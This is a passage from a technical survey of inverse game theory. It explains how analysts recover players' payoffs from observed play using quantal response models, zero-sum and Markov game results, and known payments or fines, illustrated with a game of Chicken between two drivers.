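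When a signal tells the simulated drivers what to do, the correlated-equilibrium estimator predicts 86.4% of actions correctly, compared with 41.8% for the convex program. For drivers without a signal, the researchers report accuracy only for the noisy-response estimator, which predicts 72.6% correctly. In that case, the correlated-equilibrium estimator puts all its weight on the corner where the drivers randomize independently.

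## Assuming noisy choices: quantal response models

Quantal response models add noise to each player's own choice, rather than to whole outcomes as Honorio and Ortiz do. A player usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one, and does so less often the more it would lower their payoff. With trivial payoffs no action is better than another, so the player takes all of them equally often, and any other behavior rules those payoffs out. The analyst can therefore exclude trivial payoffs without a margin or a count of equilibria, but must assume a distribution for the noise, which also affects which of the remaining payoffs fit.

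### The logit formula

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. Each player calculates the expected payoff of every action, given how often the others take theirs, adds a random shock to each payoff, and takes the action with the highest sum. In equilibrium, the frequencies players respond to match those their responses produce. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) write in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the shocks can be read as mistakes in calculating a payoff or as real motives that the analyst has left out.

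Most applications assume that the shocks are independent draws from one extreme value distribution. If $\bar u(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$, the probabilities then satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(a)}{p(a')} = \lambda\,\big[\bar u(a) - \bar u(a')\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how closely the player follows its payoffs. At $\lambda = 0$ it chooses uniformly at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. The same formula describes a player who maximizes expected payoff plus $1/\lambda$ times the entropy of its choices, so machine learning researchers call these games entropy-regularized.

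Payoffs enter the formula only as differences between a player's own actions, multiplied by $\lambda$. Adding trivial payoffs therefore has no effect, as in the earlier models. Doubling every payoff and halving $\lambda$ also has no effect.

Uneven play rules out trivial payoffs, but players can also choose evenly when payoffs are not trivial. In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose each sign a third of the time whether they play for nothing or for a million dollars, because every sign does equally well against an opponent who plays this way.

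### Drivers who yield two thirds of the time

Suppose two drivers with the same payoffs choose independently and each yields two thirds of the time. The expected gain from yielding is $(2x+y)/3$, and the odds of yielding are 2 to 1, so

$$\log 2 = \lambda\,\frac{2x+y}{3}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 2\lambda x + \lambda y = 3\log 2 \approx 2.08.$$

An analyst who assumed a Nash equilibrium would get the line $y = -2x$, which passes through both the trivial payoffs, $x = y = 0$, and the true payoffs, $x = -1$ and $y = 2$. The logit equation shifts this line, so it excludes both. At the true payoffs, the right side of the logit equation is zero for every $\lambda$, so it cannot equal $\log 2$.

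If the recovered $x$ is negative, $y$ must exceed $-2x$, so the independent-play prediction is above 2/3. The table shows five points on the new line. The last two columns give the driver's response to opponents whose behavior is fixed.

| $\lambda x$ | $\lambda y$ | Independent-play prediction | Yields to a driver who always yields | Yields to a driver who always dares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 22.08 | 0.69 | 0.005% | nearly 100% |
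| −1 | 4.08 | 0.80 | 27% | 98% |
| 0 | 2.08 | 1 | 50% | 89% |
| 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | −1.92 | 0.49 | 88% | 13% |

All five rows fit the data equally well. In the first row, the noise is small compared with the incentives, and the prediction is close to the true 2/3. In the fourth row, the driver ignores what the other driver does, and in the last, the driver wants to do the same as the other.

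In every row, yielding is better on average by $0.69/\lambda$, so the logit analyst has to treat each decision to dare as a mistake or the result of an omitted motive. In the Nash equilibrium, daring is as good as yielding, so the logit analyst gets the wrong answer if the drivers really are in that equilibrium. An analyst who assumes Nash play also gets the wrong answer if drivers with Aumann's payoffs make logit mistakes. Those drivers would yield 57% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 63% at $\lambda = 5$, and the analyst would report those figures as the prediction.

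In other games the two models' predictions can differ much more. In the traveler's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever made it also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that for some payoffs the Nash equilibrium is at the low end of the possible claims while the logit equilibrium is concentrated almost entirely at the high end.

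The logit model has no traffic light either, so it predicts crashes that never occur in the original Chicken data.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff table describes both players and the choices of both provide information about it. Assuming the game is zero-sum also leaves fewer trivial payoffs. If the row player's payoff depends only on the column player's action, the table is trivial for the row player but not for the column player, whose action determines the payoff. A table is trivial for both players only if it is constant.

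Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study this case with a known $\lambda$. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the logit formula gives $m-1$ equations for one player and $n-1$ for the other. If payoffs are also a weighted sum of $d$ known features, these equations are linear in the weights. They prove that the observed equilibrium determines the weights uniquely if and only if the equations' coefficient matrix has rank $d$, meaning that any change in the weights would violate at least one equation.

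An unrestricted table never meets this condition, because it has $mn$ entries and there are only $m+n-2$ equations. With ten actions per player, there are 100 unknowns and 18 equations. A feature with the same value in every cell also violates the condition, so the condition rules out the freedom to add a constant. Rock-paper-scissors fails even with one feature, the stake, because its coefficient is zero when both players choose each action with equal probability. The analyst therefore has to check the condition at the observed play and cannot guarantee it by choosing good features.

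When the condition holds, the analyst can estimate the frequencies, take logarithms and solve for the weights by least squares. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, but rare actions make it large because their log odds are hard to estimate. When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the set of weight vectors that fit, up to a maximum length. They also suggest the shortest vector in the set as a single answer. If play is uneven, this vector cannot be zero, whereas minimizing length under the plain equilibrium inequalities always gives zero.

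### Separating λ from the size of the payoffs

An analyst rarely knows $\lambda$. The equations determine only the weights multiplied by $\lambda$, so a careful player with little at stake and a careless player with a lot at stake can behave identically.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, separate $\lambda$ from the weights by requiring the weight vector to have length 1. They estimate the product of the two by least squares, then take its length as the estimate of $\lambda$ and its direction as the weights. They prove that the answer is unique if and only if the same rank condition holds and play is not uniform. The second requirement is redundant, because with full rank, non-zero weights always produce some non-zero log odds.

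In their simulation, two players have ten actions each, payoffs have five features, and the true temperature, $1/\lambda$, is 2. After 10,000 observations, the average error in the weights is 0.124. An older method requires the temperature to be set in advance. Its error is 0.140 when the temperature is set to the correct value of 2, 0.503 when it is set to 1, and 1.045 when it is set to 4.

These figures are weaker evidence for the new method than they seem. Assuming a temperature of 1 makes the estimated weights half as long as the true ones, which alone gives an error of 0.5, and assuming 4 makes them twice as long, which alone gives an error of 1. Both methods solve the same least-squares problem, so rescaling the older method's weights to length 1 would make the two answers identical. The new method beats even the older method with the correct temperature because it uses the length of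 the true weights, which the researchers set to 1.

An analyst cannot know the length of the weight vector for real players. Virk and colleagues show that assuming the wrong length leaves the direction of the weights unchanged and multiplies the estimated temperature by the same factor as the length. Their rule for setting the length therefore chooses a unit, and the estimated temperature is meaningful only relative to it. This does not affect the independent-play prediction, but any claim that one group of players is more rational than another depends on assuming that both groups have equally large stakes.

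The rule isn't enough for the two drivers because their example gives only one equation for two unknowns. Every row of the table therefore remains possible with a suitable $\lambda$.

### Games that are not zero-sum

A game can have several quantal response equilibria. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that guarantees exactly one for any positive amount of noise. The condition is that $v \cdot Cv \ge 0$ for every vector $v$, where the matrix $C$ contains all the costs the players impose on each other and on themselves.

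This condition guarantees that given payoffs lead to only one equilibrium, but it doesn't determine how many payoffs lead to a given equilibrium. It is also restrictive. In an ordinary payoff table, an action's payoff doesn't depend on how often the player takes it, so the condition requires the interaction between two players to be zero-sum. Two drivers with the same payoffs satisfy it only if $x = y$, which excludes every game of Chicken. The condition isn't necessary for a unique equilibrium, though, since Aumann's payoffs violate it and still lead to only one equilibrium when $\lambda = 1$.

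Yu and colleagues mainly want to design tolls and subsidies that lead to a chosen equilibrium. In their first example, four rovers start at the top, bottom, left and right of a field, and each wants to reach the opposite side. A straight path has length 2 and a semicircle has length $\pi$. With $\lambda = 10$ in the notation used here, each rover takes the straight path 99.998% of the time, and they collide in the middle. Yu and colleagues look for the smallest $C$ that makes the counterclockwise semicircle cheaper than each alternative by a margin $\varepsilon$ when the other rovers take it too. Setting $C = 0$ fails even without a margin because the straight path is then cheaper. The margin keeps mistakes rare, and the known noise level sets the scale for measuring it. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a rover takes its semicircle at least 98.7% of the time if the others keep to theirs.

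The researchers note that changing only the path lengths would produce the same behavior, but would describe rovers that go the long way round even on an empty field. Both explanations fit the target behavior, so the choice between them depends on which costs the analyst allows to vary. They also acknowledge that finding costs is trivial when the target is a single known action for each player, because the analyst can give that action the lowest cost.

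For targets that involve randomizing, or that the designer can describe only by their quality, they use a second method. It adjusts $C$ step by step, recalculates the equilibrium each time, and caps the size of $C$. In the example, three drone companies would otherwise each serve only their home area of Austin. As the cap rises, the computed costs spread deliveries almost evenly over nine areas. A $C$ of zero is again not a risk, because it predicts the wrong behavior, but the search can stop at a local optimum.

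Freihaut and Ramponi return to their stag hunters to show what noise adds to a single observed equilibrium. Both hunters now get 3 if they both hunt stag, 1 if they both hunt hare, and nothing otherwise. One has $\lambda = 0.5$ and hunts stag 78% of the time, and the other has $\lambda = 1$ and does so 89% of the time. If $g$ is the gain from hunting stag when the partner does, and $h$ the gain when the partner hunts hare, then

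$$0.89\,g + 0.11\,h = \frac{\log(0.78/0.22)}{0.5}, \qquad 0.78\,g + 0.22\,h = \log\frac{0.89}{0.11}.$$

The solution is approximately $g = 3$ and $h = -1$, the true values, and it rules out both misleading payoff tables that fitted when the hunters always chose stag. But it depends on the hunters having the same payoffs and different, known values of $\lambda$. If the two values were equal and both hunters behaved alike, the two equations would be the same and leave a line of solutions, as they do for the drivers.

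Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on regularization to guarantee a single equilibrium. The game does have only one at these noise levels, but if both hunters had $\lambda = 5$, it would have one equilibrium in which each hunts stag less than 1% of the time and another in which both almost always hunt stag.

### Rewards in Markov games

In a Markov game the players meet repeatedly, and their actions influence which state comes next. Trivial payoffs then take a less obvious form. Choose any number $V(s)$ for each state $s$, and pay a player

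$$V(s) - \gamma\,V(s')$$

whenever play moves from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each payment depends on the player's action, since the action influences $s'$. But when we add up the discounted payments, the term subtracted in one period cancels the term added in the next, and the total is $V$ at the starting state whatever anyone does.

Freihaut and Ramponi describe every reward that fits a Nash equilibrium without randomization as such payments minus a penalty for the player who alone deviates. The formula in their February 2025 version allows no other freedom, so in a one-shot stag hunt it would fix a hunter's payoffs when the partner hunts hare. But in their own example they correctly say that those payoffs can be anything.

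With logit noise, uneven play rules out rewards that consist only of these canceling payments. The observed play then determines only the average of a player's reward for each action over the other player's actions, and only if the analyst knows the value of future states. Freihaut and Ramponi show that rewards are unique up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward is the sum of one term for each player's action. In a one-shot game this means $x = y$, as in the method of Reddy and colleagues, so there is no strategic interaction. Liao and colleagues instead use features whose weights are the same in every state, so each state adds equations. The reward at a given step is then unique if and only if the rank condition holds at that step and at every later one.

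Noise helps only if the players make mistakes often enough to measure. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of observations grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the probability of the rarest action, so halving $\Delta$ raises the bound sixteenfold. A rover at $\lambda = 10$ would take a given semicircle about once in 90,000 runs.

### Varying the opponent's behavior

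The table for the drivers suggests another way to learn $\lambda x$ and $\lambda y$. A driver's response to someone who always yields depends only on $\lambda x$, and its response to someone who always dares depends only on $\lambda y$. An analyst who saw both responses would know which row was right without restricting the payoffs.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, develop this idea for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with known logit noise. For example, a wildlife agency planning patrols has to anticipate how poachers will respond. The aim is to infer payoffs that let the leader choose a nearly optimal policy, even if they are not the follower's exact payoffs. They prove that this can be impossible when the leader uses only one policy. In some games, whichever policy that is, no method, however many responses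 it uses, can guarantee with probability above one half that the leader's loss stays below a certain positive amount.

Their algorithm therefore chooses policies that reveal more about the follower. After $K$ interactions, with $d$ features, it guarantees a loss of order $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a better dependence on $K$. The result applies when the leader can experiment and the follower knows the leader's policy. These conditions are realistic for patrols, but seldom for an economist with old records of market entry.

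### Can noise explain anything?

All of these results take the distribution of the shocks as given. Haile and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that, for any finite game with any payoffs, and any frequencies in which every action has a positive probability, some distribution of shocks makes those frequencies a quantal response equilibrium. The shocks can be independent across a player's actions with a mean of zero, or identically distributed across actions, but in general not both.

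The result brings trivial payoffs back. Give the drivers payoffs of zero, and add a shock to yielding that is $+1$ two thirds of the time and $-2$ one third of the time. Its mean is zero, and a driver yields exactly when it is positive, which is two thirds of the time. For shocks with identical distributions, spin a pointer on a dial marked from 0 to 3. Let the shock to daring be the number it stops at, and the shock to yielding the number one unit further round. Both numbers are equally likely to fall anywhere on the dial, but the second is larger two thirds of the time. (Subtracting 1.5 from both makes their means zero.)

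Fixing the noise distribution does not make the model testable in the inverse problem either. Haile and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Steven Berry that, for any noise distribution and any choice frequencies, some payoffs reproduce those frequencies. For the drivers, one such set of payoffs is $x = y = 0.69/\lambda$, which describes someone who mildly prefers to yield and ignores the other driver. With one game and unrestricted payoffs, a logit analyst can therefore reject trivial payoffs, but can reject the model itself only if the players' choices are not independent.

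Goeree and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the objection. They accept the mathematics. In their own example, one option is worth 1 and another is worth 2. A shock adds 2 to the value of the worse option with probability 0.9 and subtracts 18 with probability 0.1, so a person chooses that option 90% of the time. They regard such noise as nonsensical and propose four requirements to exclude it: every action has a positive probability, probabilities change continuously with payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely, and actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones. They call an equilibrium that meets these requirements regular.

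Even without the logit formula, these requirements rule out trivial payoffs when play is uneven. If one action is more likely than another whenever its payoff is higher, and less likely whenever its payoff is lower, then by continuity the two must be equally likely when their payoffs are equal. For the drivers, the requirements imply $2x + y > 0$ in place of the logit equation. The true payoffs still violate this condition, and any payoffs that satisfy it with $x$ below zero still give a prediction above 2/3. All regular models therefore shift the prediction in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the formula.

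Whether the requirements are reasonable depends on what the shocks represent. The reply is convincing for laboratory experiments, where the experimenter sets the payoffs in money and the shocks are mostly mistakes, because it is hard to see why people would usually choose the worse option. Laboratory data can also contradict the restrictions, so they are testable. Haile and colleagues describe experiments in which a single $\lambda$ for both players did not fit, so the researchers gave each player a separate one. In another case, independent, identically distributed shocks did not fit, and adding risk aversion to the payoffs restored the fit.

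The reply is weaker for field data, where the shocks include everything the analyst has left out. The shock of $+1$ or $-2$ describes a driver who usually has a slight reason to yield but is in a great hurry one time in three. Such a driver makes sense but violates the fourth requirement, yielding more often than daring although both actions have the same expected payoff. An analyst who imposed regularity would read the driver's schedule as a preference for yielding.

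In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues later acknowledged concerns about the choice of formula and about whether the model can be refuted. They proposed a version that predicts a set of possible frequencies without a formula for the noise. Haile and colleagues recommend limiting how the noise may vary between related games, so that the model has to predict how behavior changes from one game to the next. This approach requires an analyst to observe several games and know how their payoffs differ.

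## Observing payoffs, or changing them by known amounts: Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett

All the rules so far add an assumption to data on behavior. Sometimes an analyst can collect data on the payoffs instead, either by observing what the players earned or by changing their payoffs by a known amount and observing how they respond. *Efficiently Characterizing Games Consistent with Perturbed Equilibrium Observations* studies both methods. Either can exclude trivial payoffs, but only observing earnings gives information about the part of a player's payoff that depends only on the other players' actions.

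### The diameter of the consistent set

Ziani and colleagues suppose the analyst sees play in several versions of a two-player game, for instance in different towns. Each version's payoffs differ from those of an underlying game by at most $\delta$, and play in each version is a correlated equilibrium. They assume nothing about how the players select an equilibrium or how the differences are distributed.

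The all-constant game fits any such observations, and Ziani and colleagues point out that no method can rule it out without discarding games that fit the data. They therefore report the set of all games that fit, along with its diameter, which is the most that any single payoff can differ between two games in the set. If the diameter is small, every game in the set is close to the true one.

To calculate the diameter, a computer finds, for each payoff, the two consistent games that differ most in that payoff. If $\delta$ is measured by the maximum difference, each search is a linear program, so a game with two players and ten actions each requires 200 linear programs. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* measures the error in its estimate of the consistent set as the greatest distance from any table in either the true or the estimated set to the other set.

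If payoff tables are unrestricted and the data cover only behavior, the diameter is infinite no matter how much play the analyst sees, because adding the same constant to every payoff, however large, doesn't change what the players do. An analyst who only wants to predict behavior should therefore calculate the range of the differences $x$ and $y$ rather than of the payoffs. For the original Chicken data, the range of the differences is also infinite, because the data don't determine their scale.

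### Observing average payoffs

Suppose the analyst also learns each player's average payoff in each observed equilibrium. Ziani and colleagues give the examples of two firms that publish their quarterly revenue and of drivers whose time in traffic an observer can record. (Revenue is a firm's payoff only if its costs don't vary with its actions, and time is a driver's payoff only if the driver cares about nothing else.)

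One average payoff is not enough to determine a player's payoff table. A driver in Aumann's Chicken example earns 5 on average, which rules out a table of zeros but not a table with 5 in every cell. The game has other equilibria, though, and if the drivers play four sufficiently different ones, the driver's four average payoffs determine the payoff in every cell.

| Observed play | Both yield | Only column dares | Only row dares | Both dare | Row driver's average |
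|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column always dares, row always yields | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Row always dares, column always yields | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Traffic light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Independent play | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4⅔ |

The first two rows give $b = 2$ and $c = 7$. The third then gives $a = 6$, and the fourth gives $d = 0$. This is the first method to recover the 4 units by which a driver prefers an opponent who yields.

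When the versions differ slightly, the answer is only approximate. Let $E$ be the matrix whose rows are the observed equilibria, with one column for each outcome, and suppose that it has as many independent rows as there are outcomes. If $G$ and $\hat G$ are one player's payoffs in any two consistent games, written as lists, then

$$\max_o |G_o - \hat G_o| \;\le\; 2\,\lVert E^{-1}\rVert_\infty\,\delta,$$

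where $\lVert E^{-1}\rVert_\infty$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $E^{-1}$. The proof is short. In each observed equilibrium, both explanations must reproduce the same average payoff, and each may differ by up to $\delta$ from its own underlying game. The averages of $G$ and $\hat G$ can therefore differ by at most $2\delta$, and multiplying by $E^{-1}$ converts these averages back into payoffs.

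For the four equilibria in the table, $\lVert E^{-1}\rVert_\infty$ is 25. If the payoffs vary by up to 0.1 between occasions, the bound on the error is 5, almost as large as the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the game. This bound comes entirely from the crash payoff, $d$. Crashes occur in only one of the four equilibria, in one of every nine encounters, so a small error in that equilibrium's average payoff becomes a large error in $d$. By the same argument, the error is at most 1 in $a$ and 0.2 in $b$ and $c$.

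A matrix is nearly singular if one of its rows is almost a combination of the others. Here that means the analyst has seen much the same play over and over, with too little variation to tell which outcome earned what. Ziani and colleagues show with an example that the bound is then nearly as tight as possible. Each of four observed equilibria makes one outcome slightly more likely than the other three, say 26% against about 24.7%. The player's averages are 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and $\delta$ is 0.1. One explanation is that every underlying payoff is zero and that each version adds or subtracts 0.1 throughout. Another is that the player gets 10 when the other player takes the first action and −10 when it takes the second, with changes of less than 0.07 between versions. The two explanations disagree by 10 in every cell, and the bound allows 22.4. If the four equilibria are more alike, both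 figures grow in about the same proportion. (As printed, the example has payoffs that depend on the player's own action, which would break the equilibrium conditions. The version here corrects that.)

Both explanations in this example are trivial, so they predict the same behavior. They differ only in how much the player benefits from what the other player does.

The proof of the bound doesn't use the assumption that play is an equilibrium. With enough averages, the analyst is solving linear equations, which would work even if the players chose at random. Assuming equilibrium even hinders the analyst by limiting which play can be observed. Ziani and colleagues mention the ideal case in which $E$ is the identity matrix and each outcome occurs with certainty in one of the observations. But such data can come only from an almost trivial game, because if every outcome is an equilibrium of some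 version, no player in the underlying game can gain or lose more than $2\delta$ by changing its own action.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, so the analyst can learn only its average payoff. Ziani and colleagues suggest assuming that outcomes that never occur are worse than any that do. This is right for the crash in Chicken but wrong in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, where both players would be better off cooperating. An analyst who made the assumption there would conclude that mutual defection is the best the players can do.

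### Known changes to payoffs

The second kind of data comes from changes in payoffs whose size the analyst knows, such as a new tax. Suppose the police fine drivers for daring. A fine of $f$ raises both $x$ and $y$ by $f$, so a driver who sees the signal for Dare keeps daring as long as $x + f \le 0$. If drivers obey this signal up to a fine of 1 and no further, then

$$x = -1 .$$

Now suppose that the police pay drivers to dare. A subsidy of $g$ lowers both $x$ and $y$ by $g$, and a driver who sees the signal for Yield obeys as long as $(x+y)/2 - g \ge 0$. If drivers resist the subsidy up to 1/2, then

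$$x + y = 1, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad y = 2 .$$

The analyst can recover both incentives, including their scale, from the two thresholds, and the independent-play prediction is the correct 2/3. No normalization is needed because the fine and the subsidy set the unit for payoffs. The payoffs can't be trivial, since a driver with no preference between the two actions would switch actions for even the smallest fine or subsidy.

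These thresholds are the conditional margins of 1 and 1/2 for the two signals. Here the analyst measures the margins, whereas under the margin rules the analyst had to assume how large they were, or that they were as large as possible.

The drivers' behavior under fines and subsidies still doesn't reveal the part of a driver's payoff that depends only on the other driver's action. To find that part, the analyst needs average payoffs, but far fewer than before. Once $x$ and $y$ are known, only two unknowns remain among the four payoffs, so two averages are enough if the other driver yields with a different frequency in each. The traffic light and independent play would not work as the two cases, because the other driver yields two thirds of the time in both. For two players with ten actions each, the number of averages needed per player falls from 100 to 10.

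The second threshold also depends on drivers following the light whenever doing so is an equilibrium, an assumption Ziani and colleagues do not make. Suppose that with a subsidy of 0.6 the drivers ignore the light and only the column driver dares. This is an equilibrium under the true payoffs, but also under $x = -1$ and $y = 3$, where following the light would have been an equilibrium too. The analyst cannot tell whether the drivers had to abandon the light or could have followed it, and so has no upper limit on $y$. Without assuming anything about which equilibrium the drivers choose, the analyst can be sure of getting an upper limit by raising the subsidy above 2, but then both drivers always dare and crash every time. The fine does not have this problem, because above a fine of 1 both drivers always yield, and this can be an equilibrium only if $x + f \ge 0$.

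### Simulations of entry and competition

Ziani and colleagues first simulate two firms that decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns 5 if it enters alone and loses 10 if both enter. The analyst knows that a firm that stays out earns zero. They generate 500 versions of the game, adding random noise to the profits from entry.

When the analyst knows some of the changes in profits, less noise in the rest shrinks the consistent set. Larger known changes can also help, by centering the set on the true values. As with the fine, this is because a lone entrant that earns 5 stays in the market through every cut in profits smaller than 5, so its behavior reveals little until a cut exceeds that amount.

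They then ask whether a zero-sum game could explain the play, this time without telling the analyst that staying out earns zero. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the known changes have a standard deviation of 10. In the true game, the two firms' profits add up to 0, 5, 5 and −20 in the four outcomes, and the absolute values of these sums total 30. No game with a total below 21 fits when the analyst sees average profits, and none with a total below 15 fits when the analyst knows the changes. A zero-sum game has a total of 0, so none fits in either case. The known changes therefore exclude the zero table, and with it every other trivial table, because adding trivial payoffs to a game never affects whether it fits data with known changes.

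The second simulation has ten firms that choose how much of the same product to supply. The price is 1 minus 0.05 times their total output, and unit costs are around 0.01, with noise of about 0.001 between observations.

| Observed equilibria | Diameter of the consistent set for unit costs | Share of a cost of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.00033 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.000066 | 0.66% |

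This case is easy because the analyst knows how price depends on output and that costs are proportional to output. Each firm produces until the revenue from one more unit equals its unit cost, so a single observation gives the firm's exact cost on that occasion. The diameter reflects only how far that cost might be from the usual one. The known price formula also rules out trivial payoffs, since no cost proportional to output could cancel the revenue at every output level.

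The simulation is more impressive as a test of speed. Finding a consistent game for 50 firms takes less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop. For ten firms, it takes less than a minute even when costs can be polynomials of degree 10 or 12.

### Paying players who are still learning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, let the observer choose the changes to the payoffs and drop the assumption of equilibrium. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In every round, the observer can pay each player between 0 and 2, depending on the player's own action, and can send it a signal. The players see the signal but not the payment rule, and they need not know their own payoffs in advance. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the players learn well enough that, after $T$ rounds, none could have gained more than $C\sqrt T$ in total by always taking some other action after a given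 signal. Each player's average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

A search for the smallest payment that changes a player's choice can fail with such players, because they react to past payments as well as present ones. A player who has done much better than any fixed action would have can play badly for a long time before their regret becomes positive, and their actions during that time reveal nothing.

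Zhang and colleagues instead make the observer a second learner. For a single player, the observer keeps the sum of the payments on all actions fixed, and after each round shifts payment away from the actions the player has just taken. The player tries to maximize the total of payoff and payment, while the observer tries to reduce it. The average payments approach values that make all actions equally attractive, so an action worth 0.1 less than another receives 0.1 more in payment. The observer then calculates the payoff differences from the average payments.

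With several players, the observer studies one at a time and pays the others 2 whenever they take the action specified by their signal. In Aumann's units, where payoffs run from 0 to 7, the payments run from 0 to 14. If the column driver always yields, the row driver's average payments approach 7.5 for Yield and 6.5 for Dare, which gives $x = -1$. If the column driver always dares, the averages approach 6 and 8, which gives $y = 2$.

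The method recovers every payoff up to a term that depends only on the others' actions, and needs neither a normalization nor a traffic light. With $n$ players, at most $m$ actions each and $M$ outcomes in total, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{n m^3 M^3 + n^4 m^4 M^2 C^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

No method can manage with fewer than $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For $C = 1$ and an error of 0.01, this is 2,500 rounds.

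The payments are also large. The observer pays the driver under study about 7 per encounter and the other driver 14, whereas each earns 5 with the traffic light and no payments. Zhang and colleagues prove that in some games the total payment must grow in proportion to the number of rounds needed to learn a game with one fewer player. Their example adds a player whose favourite action makes everyone else's choices irrelevant, so the observer must pay that player to choose another action in every round that reveals anything.

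Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, return to searching for thresholds. To avoid the influence of past payments, they use a new signal for each payment level and assume that players start learning afresh each time. They test two levels at each step, because a player close to its threshold may not settle on either action. They count a result as clear if the player takes the tested action at least three quarters of the time or at most one quarter, and prove that at least one of the two levels gives a clear result. The number of rounds is of order $M n^3 C^2/\varepsilon^2$, which grows much more slowly with the size of the game.

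To measure $y$, either method has to make drivers crash, which they never do in the original data. Yorulmaz and Başar would hold the column driver at Dare and raise the row driver's payment for daring until the row driver dares most of the time. Zhang and colleagues would push the row driver towards indifference between yielding and crashing. Crashes are harmless in a laboratory game, but they rule out both methods on a real road.

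An observer without money can vary the signals instead. In *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026) consider a moderator who chooses the probability of each combination of recommendations, announces these probabilities, and watches whether players obey. In the Chicken example, the moderator could raise the share of Yield signals that come with a yielding opponent. Drivers with Aumann's payoffs obey until that share passes 2/3, which is the independent-play prediction. This threshold gives the ratio of $x$ to $y$ but not their scale. For larger games, Alanqary and colleagues prove that the moderator can recover typical payoffs up to each player's scale and trivial part, provided that no action is always at least as good as another. To do this, the moderator has to see every deviation that would not make a player worse off. If players always choose their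 best action, the moderator cannot distinguish some games with different incentives.

### What players must make of the payments

The fine and the subsidy reveal the drivers' payoffs only if the drivers know about them and understand their effects. The players in Zhang and colleagues' method need to know less, because they can learn from what they receive, but they must take part for thousands of rounds while their payoffs stay the same.

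All the methods that use payments also assume that money adds to a player's payoff at a constant rate. If both drivers value every unit of money at half a unit of payoff, only the scale of the answer is wrong. But suppose losing money feels twice as bad as gaining the same amount feels good. Drivers told to dare then obey only if the fine for daring is at most 1/2, while those told to yield still obey if the subsidy for daring is at most 1/2. The analyst calculates $x = -0.5$ and $y = 1.5$, and predicts that drivers will yield 3/4 of the time without the light instead of 2/3. Paying drivers to yield instead of fining them for daring would avoid this error, but it would not help if a second payment is worth less to a driver than the first.

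Finally, players must respond to each signal without regard to earlier or later ones. A driver who carries habits from one signal to the next, or who looks ahead, breaks the assumption that learning starts afresh with each signal. Zhang and colleagues want to use the recovered payoffs to steer players towards outcomes the observer prefers, at the lowest cost in payments. A driver who expects this has a reason to hold out for more money than it actually loses by yielding. The limit on regret rules out holding out for long, but a driver who stood to gain enough later would not respect that limit.
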